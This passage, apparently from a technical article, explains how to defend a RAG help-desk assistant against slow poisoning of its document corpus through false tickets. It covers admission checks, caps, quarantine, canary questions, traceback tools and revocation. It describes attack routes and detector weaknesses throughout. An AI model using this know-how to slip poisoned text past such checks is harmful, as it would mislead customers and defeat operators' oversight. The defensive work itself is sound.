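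A milder option is to let new writers in but raise an alert. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* describes a monitoring rule that does this the first time an account changes a Bedrock knowledge base. By default, the rule misses direct additions and deletions of documents, which Elastic considers the main route for poisoning, because Bedrock doesn't log them unless the operator turns that logging on. Even with full logging, the rule would not catch the help desk's attacker, because the log would record a false ticket under the connector's account, which has been adding documents every day for years.

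Unsigned webhooks need a different check. The sending system and the help desk can share a secret, which the sender combines with the message and the current time to calculate a short code. The help desk repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks invented tickets posted by someone who has found the webhook's address.

Signing does not stop a *replay*, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. If the company really did allow only 14 days three years ago, anyone who kept that notice and its code could resend both, and both would still be genuine. The help desk should therefore refuse messages more than a few minutes old and keep a record of recent message identifiers so that it accepts each message only once. This requires the two systems' clocks to agree, and the sender must sign a message again if an outage delays it. An attacker can still file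 a false ticket through the ordinary customer form, and the ticketing system will sign it and send it on.

To stop those tickets, the help desk can grant the right to state policy by author instead of by connector. The intake software would look up each ticket's author in the provenance record and keep customers' tickets out of answers about refunds. All 42 false tickets would fail this check. The company would have to maintain a list of who may write about what. Like a minimum trust tier, the rule depends on the software recognising refund questions, and it does not stop a support agent from copying a customer's claim onto the wiki.

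An admission rule must cover every way into the corpus. Operators usually update a Bedrock knowledge base by synchronising it with a source, but AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* describes a way to add, update or delete files without synchronising. A check that runs only during synchronisation would miss those changes. The operator can put the check immediately before storage, where the two routes meet, or let only the intake software write to the knowledge base.

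### Caps and second readers

Caps on how many documents each account can add limit the damage when a false ticket gets past the other rules. If each account could add only one document about refunds every 30 days, the attacker could place two in six weeks from one account and would need 21 accounts to place all 42. Genuine customers would rarely notice, since few open two refund tickets in a month. A support agent who forwards customers' mail would reach the cap on the first morning, so the software has to count by original sender where it can identify one.

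An attacker can evade a cap per account by opening more accounts, but not a cap on the subject as a whole. Suppose the help desk allows at most five passages from unverified senders to state a refund deadline, and staff wrote all 20 genuine passages. If the attacker fills all five places and the system retrieves five of the 25 passages at random, three or more would be false for only about 4 per cent of questions, compared with 81 per cent by the end of the attack without the cap. A majority vote among the passages would therefore keep working. But at least one false passage would still reach the model for about 71 per cent of questions, so the cap does much less for a system that doesn't take a vote. By filling the places, the attacker would also shut out genuine customers, which would matter on a subject where they have something to add.

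The company can require a second person to approve claims that could cost customers money. Reading 2,000 documents a day would take 100 hours at three minutes each, and AWS also considers manual checks of every document unfeasible at scale. Software can make the workload manageable by passing on only the documents that contradict the official refund deadline. During the attack, that would be about three documents a day, two of them ordinary mistakes. A reviewer with the policy open could read them in under ten minutes and would have a good chance of rejecting the false notice on the first day.

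Trail of Bits also recommends ongoing human review of the stored documents. It warns developers not to leave this to a forum's moderators, whose goals may differ from the developers' own, and advises recording reviewers' actions in each document's lineage. If a false notice turns up later, the operator can see who approved it and recheck that person's other approvals.

### Quarantine and provisional visibility

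The operator has to decide whether searches can return a document before its checks finish. Full quarantine prevents this, while *provisional visibility* allows it for a limited time. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* proposes a way to enforce that limit and compares it with the alternatives.

Each document in this system has one of four main states:

- *Provisional*: the checks are still running, and the search can return the document.
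- *Trusted*: the document has passed, and the search can return it.
- *Hidden*: time ran out before the document passed, and the search skips it.
- *Revoked*: the operator or a later alert has withdrawn the document, and the search skips it.

A hidden document that passes late becomes trusted without returning to the provisional state, so no document gets a second unchecked period. To pass, it needs positive results from both a check on its source and a check on its content.

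If *T* is the deadline and δ is the time the system takes to stop returning a document after the deadline, then

unchecked exposure ≤ *T* + δ

With a one-second deadline and a 0.43-second delay, the search could return an unchecked document for at most 1.43 seconds. This limit holds only if a separate timer hides the documents. If the hiding jobs shared a queue with the checks, a backlog would delay both. In a simulation with a 50-fold backlog, exposure stayed at about *T* with a separate timer and rose to 50 times *T* without one.

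The researchers then tested the system on their newsgroup posts with a one-second deadline. In each of five runs, they added six false passages while the checks were far behind. The table gives the median number of times the search returned a false passage.

| Admission policy | False passages returned | When a genuine document first became retrievable |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49 | At once |
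| Visible during checks, no deadline | 34 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Visible during checks, with the deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |
| Full quarantine | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |

When the checks kept up, the search returned a false passage three times with or without the deadline. The deadline does not weaken a false passage while the search can return it. A two-second deadline gave twice as many false results as a one-second deadline.

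The advantage for genuine documents is smaller than it appears in the table. During the backlog, every genuine document reached its deadline before its checks finished. Each was retrievable for about a second, disappeared for about 5.3 seconds, and then came back. Full quarantine took the same 6.3 seconds in total, so the only gain was the first second of availability. That might be worth having for a service that reports outages as they happen. A help desk doesn't need a refund ticket within milliseconds and should choose full quarantine.

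### When the check itself is wrong

Those experiments were designed to test the timing, so the researchers gave the verifier the answers and it was always right. When they instead made it wrongly approve one, two or three of the six false passages, the median number of false results rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively.

The researchers also tried a real detector. It measures how similar the two halves of a passage are and how far the passage lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus, then adds the two scores. They set its threshold on one group of documents and tested it on another. It caught nearly every false document of the type they had tuned it for, but only about 6 per cent of another type. When they replayed its verdicts on 300 new documents, it wrongly approved 38 false ones. All 38 were still retrievable when the experiment ended, under both full quarantine and provisional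 visibility. Twenty-nine genuine documents ended up unretrievable.

Neither of the detector's scores depends on whether a refund deadline is correct. If the detector caught the help desk's false notices at the lower of the two rates, about 39 of the 42 would pass, become trusted and stay until they expired about 90 days later. Even a one-second timer has no effect on a document that has passed, so the quality of the check matters far more to the help desk than the speed of the timer.

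A quarantine of several days can give slower checks time to work. The cumulative-sum alarm for contradictions takes about two weeks on average to react to this attack, and it can count notices while they are still in quarantine. If the help desk quarantined every ticket that stated a refund deadline, held it for 14 days, and the alarm went off on day 15, one false notice would be in use instead of 15. The operator could discard the other 14 before they affected any customer. In some attacks the alarm would take longer, and more false notices would get through. Genuine tickets about deadlines would also reach the assistant two weeks late, but this would do little harm if the official policy were exempt from quarantine.

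### Making the search skip a document

Quarantine and removal both depend on the search leaving out documents that are still in the database. One method runs the search as usual, then discards any result whose record is marked hidden. This takes effect immediately, but it can leave the model with fewer than five passages. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* hid 30 per cent of a corpus and fetched twice as many passages as needed. The search still came up short 0.7 per cent of the time when the hidden documents were scattered, 8 per cent when they clustered on certain subjects, and 26 per cent when they were those nearest to the test questions. Fetching four times as many passages solved the problem in all three cases.

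A quarantine for refund tickets hides documents on one subject, so the help desk should plan for the clustered case.

The other method filters inside the database's own index. It returned a full set of results, but hidden documents took longer to disappear from them. On the Milvus database, the delay was typically about 0.3 seconds and sometimes over 0.4 under two of the four read-consistency settings. Under the other two, no completed search returned a hidden document. These tests used a single machine and small or artificial collections, so they are weak evidence of how a large installation would behave.

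### Asking the same questions every day

Some false documents will get past any admission check, so the operator also needs to notice when answers change. AWS recommends continuous evaluation and mentions sets of prompts with target answers as one method. After each day's intake, the help desk could ask its assistant a few questions about the refund deadline and compare the replies with the official limit of 30 days.

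The table shows estimates of how soon this would work, assuming the system retrieves five passages at random for each question from the 20 genuine ones and the false ones that have arrived so far. The chance that the retrieved false passages change the answer comes from Zou and colleagues' results for Natural Questions.

| Day | False passages so far | One test question gets the wrong answer | At least one of five does |
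|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 3 | 3 | 29% | 82% |
| 7 | 7 | 50% | 97% |

On these figures, asking five questions a day would probably reveal the attack within the first three days, well before the cumulative-sum alarm. The last column is optimistic, though, because it treats the five questions as independent, and different wordings of one question tend to retrieve some of the same passages.

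In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, the attack spread to 12 to 38 per cent of related questions. At those rates, the chance that at least one of five test questions retrieves a false passage would be roughly 47 to 91 per cent, again treating the questions as independent. The operator would benefit from varying the questions as much as real customers do.

Inspecting the retrieved passages as well as the replies would reveal the attack sooner. On the first day, a false passage would reach the model for 24 per cent of questions but change the answer for only 11 per cent. A program could flag any retrieved passage that gives a deadline other than 30 days.

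Five questions on each of 200 subjects would add 1,000 questions a day, which most companies can afford. Keeping the expected answers up to date takes more effort, since every real change of policy would otherwise set off an alarm. The company should store the test questions and expected answers where no connector can reach them. If a connector copied them into the corpus, the assistant could retrieve the answers and pass the test while still giving customers the wrong deadline.

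Test questions can also cover subjects missing from the corpus, where a single false passage would have no others to compete with. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses 18 "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers the researchers had verified were absent from the corpus. The model should decline to answer them. Any answer, even a true one, counts as a violation because the model must have taken it from its training. An operator could also use such questions to detect poisoning. For example, if the help desk has never charged a restocking fee and no document mentions one, the assistant should have nothing to report about it. If it later quotes a fee and retrieves a passage to support it, somebody has added a document.

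### Tracing an answer to its passages

A failed test or a customer's complaint shows that an answer is wrong, and the operator then has to find the documents behind it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics for this. It starts from the question and the wrong answer:

1. It searches for the five passages closest to the question.
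2. A language model judges whether each passage would lead a reader to the wrong answer, and ignores whether that answer is true.
3. The system sets aside the passages that would and searches again.
4. It stops when it has five passages that would not.

Zhang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each of three question sets. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the false passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the others. Its accuracy stayed above 96 per cent when the attacker tried to mislead the judge. If the same wrong answer comes back after the flagged passages are removed, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model rather than to an attack.

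Smaller models did slightly worse as judges. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran RAGForensics with three open models. It detected 85 to 99 per cent of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question.

At the help desk, one complaint would lead to only some of the false tickets, because RAGForensics stops at the fifth harmless passage and never reaches false ones that rank lower. If the 42 false and 20 genuine passages came up in random order, the average number of false ones ahead of the fifth genuine one would be

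42 × 5 / (20 + 1) = 10

The other 32 would remain and could be retrieved for a customer who worded the question differently. This problem hardly arose in the experiments because the attacker had fitted the false texts to the exact question, so they ranked near the top. The operator should therefore repeat the search with many wordings and look for other documents that contain the same claim.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGOrigin, a similar system from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) that uses a different method. RAGOrigin works down the ranking in small batches and tests whether each batch reproduces the wrong answer, which could take it past the first few genuine passages.

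Traceback also depends on honest reports. If an attacker falsely complained that "30 days" was wrong, the judge would correctly identify every genuine refund notice as a source of that answer, and deleting those notices automatically would help the attacker. Someone has to compare the reported answer with the official policy before removing anything.

Cui and Liu narrow the search from passages to exact words. Their system, RAGCharacter, logs the full prompt behind each answer. When somebody reports a wrong answer, the system blanks out one passage at a time and has the model answer again, then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the passage that made the most difference. The researchers scored the match between the highlighted text and the false text from 0 to 1, penalizing highlights that covered too much or too little. Average scores for five attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98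 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO.

This precision would be useful if somebody had changed one number on a wiki page, because an editor could correct the number and keep the page. It matters less for a false ticket, which the help desk can delete whole. The log is useful in either case. By the time a customer complains, new documents may have changed what the search returns, and only a saved prompt shows what the model received. Keeping the log means the company has to store customers' questions and meet the privacy duties that follow.

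RAGCharacter may work less well against slow poisoning when the false text only implies the wrong answer, because it uses that answer's wording to guide its search. It also stops after three rounds by default. By the end of the attack, the system would retrieve four or five false passages for nearly half of all questions about the deadline, and three rounds might not remove them all.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also offer a detector, TRACE, that does not rely on anyone complaining. It calculates which words in the retrieved passages most influence the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. At a balanced setting it caught about 88 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean questions. On 17 clean questions for which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39 per cent. That would be a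 nuisance at the help desk, where genuine passages about the deadline ought to agree. The balanced setting also requires a phrase to recur in four of the five passages, so TRACE would probably miss the first weeks of a slow attack, when most questions retrieve only one or two false passages.

### Removing what the attacker added

Once the operator knows where some false documents came from, they can use lineage records to withdraw everything with the same origin. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, the lineage covers the document, its source and version, its ingestion batch, the embedding model, and the passage's place in the document. The researchers compared revoking by source, by batch and by item. All three methods removed every false item, but the collateral removal of clean items was about 83 per cent by source, 43 per cent by batch, and 0 per cent by item.

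Revoking single items works only if the operator has already identified every false one. "Slow Poisoning of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Unauthenticated Connectors" recommends the narrowest revocation that the evidence supports, which is the whole source if its login was stolen and the whole batch if the batch is suspect.

Revoking documents by batch removes many more genuine ones when the poisoning is slow. Suppose each day's intake at the help desk is one batch of 2,000 documents. The table shows how many genuine documents the company would lose by removing all 42 false ones.

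| What the operator removes | If all 42 arrived in one day | If one arrived each day |
|---|---|---|
| All documents from the affected days | 1,958 | 83,958 |
| Documents about refunds from those days | 5 | 210 |
| Only the false documents | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is a sensible place to start. The operator could hide all 252 refund documents from those six weeks, leave the official policy in place, and have staff read the hidden documents. At three minutes each, that takes about 13 hours, and staff can restore the genuine documents as they clear them. Hiding is better than immediate deletion because mistakes are easy to reverse and investigators can still examine the false tickets.

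The operator also has to check that removing a source removes its passages. Bedrock lets operators choose whether deleting a data source also deletes the embeddings made from it ("Delete") or keeps them ("Retain"). With "Retain", the company could disconnect the ticket system and still have every false ticket in its corpus.

### How deleted documents come back

A false ticket deleted from the vector database can return because other copies remain, including the original in the ticket system. AWS's *Delete documents from a knowledge base directly* warns that deleting a document from a knowledge base does not delete it from the connected storage folder, so a later synchronisation may bring it back. AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* explains that synchronisation skips unchanged documents but processes a document again if its content or metadata has changed. A false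 ticket could therefore be absent for weeks and return when a support agent adds a label to it.

A document deleted at its source should also be removed from the corpus. Trail of Bits recommends automating this so that the stored copy is removed promptly whenever a moderator deletes the original. This would have prevented the problem in Ask Astro, where a copy of a forum thread could remain in the database after the thread was deleted.

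Restoring from a backup is harder after a slow attack than after a sudden one. Elastic advises operators who find unauthorised changes to return the corpus to a known-good state. After a sudden attack, yesterday's backup may be clean. If the help desk keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers the attack on day 42, its oldest backup dates from day 12 and already contains 12 false notices. If 20 genuine passages state the deadline, at least one of those notices would reach the model for about 92 per cent of questions about it. A backup from before the attack, if the company had one, would lack the genuine documents added in the six weeks since.

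*Bounded Provisional Visibility* calls for *tombstones*, records that mark a document as revoked even after its passages are gone. The software has to check them whenever it restores a backup or rebuilds the index, and the operator has to keep them for as long as any copy of the document exists. The researchers did not test restoring or rebuilding, so there is no measurement of how well this works.

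A tombstone that lists only passage identifiers can stop working when the index is rebuilt. When the company changes its embedding model, the software has to embed the whole corpus again, and it may also split the documents again and give every passage a new identifier, which the tombstone would not match. A tombstone should instead record the document's identifier in the source system and a hash of its text. The identifier still works if a new converter extracts the text slightly differently, and the hash still works if somebody has copied the same text to another system.

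After a restoration, the operator should rerun the test questions before customers use the assistant again. The operator also has to recalculate the normal number of contradictions from the documents that remain, in case the alarm's current figure includes the attacker's notices.
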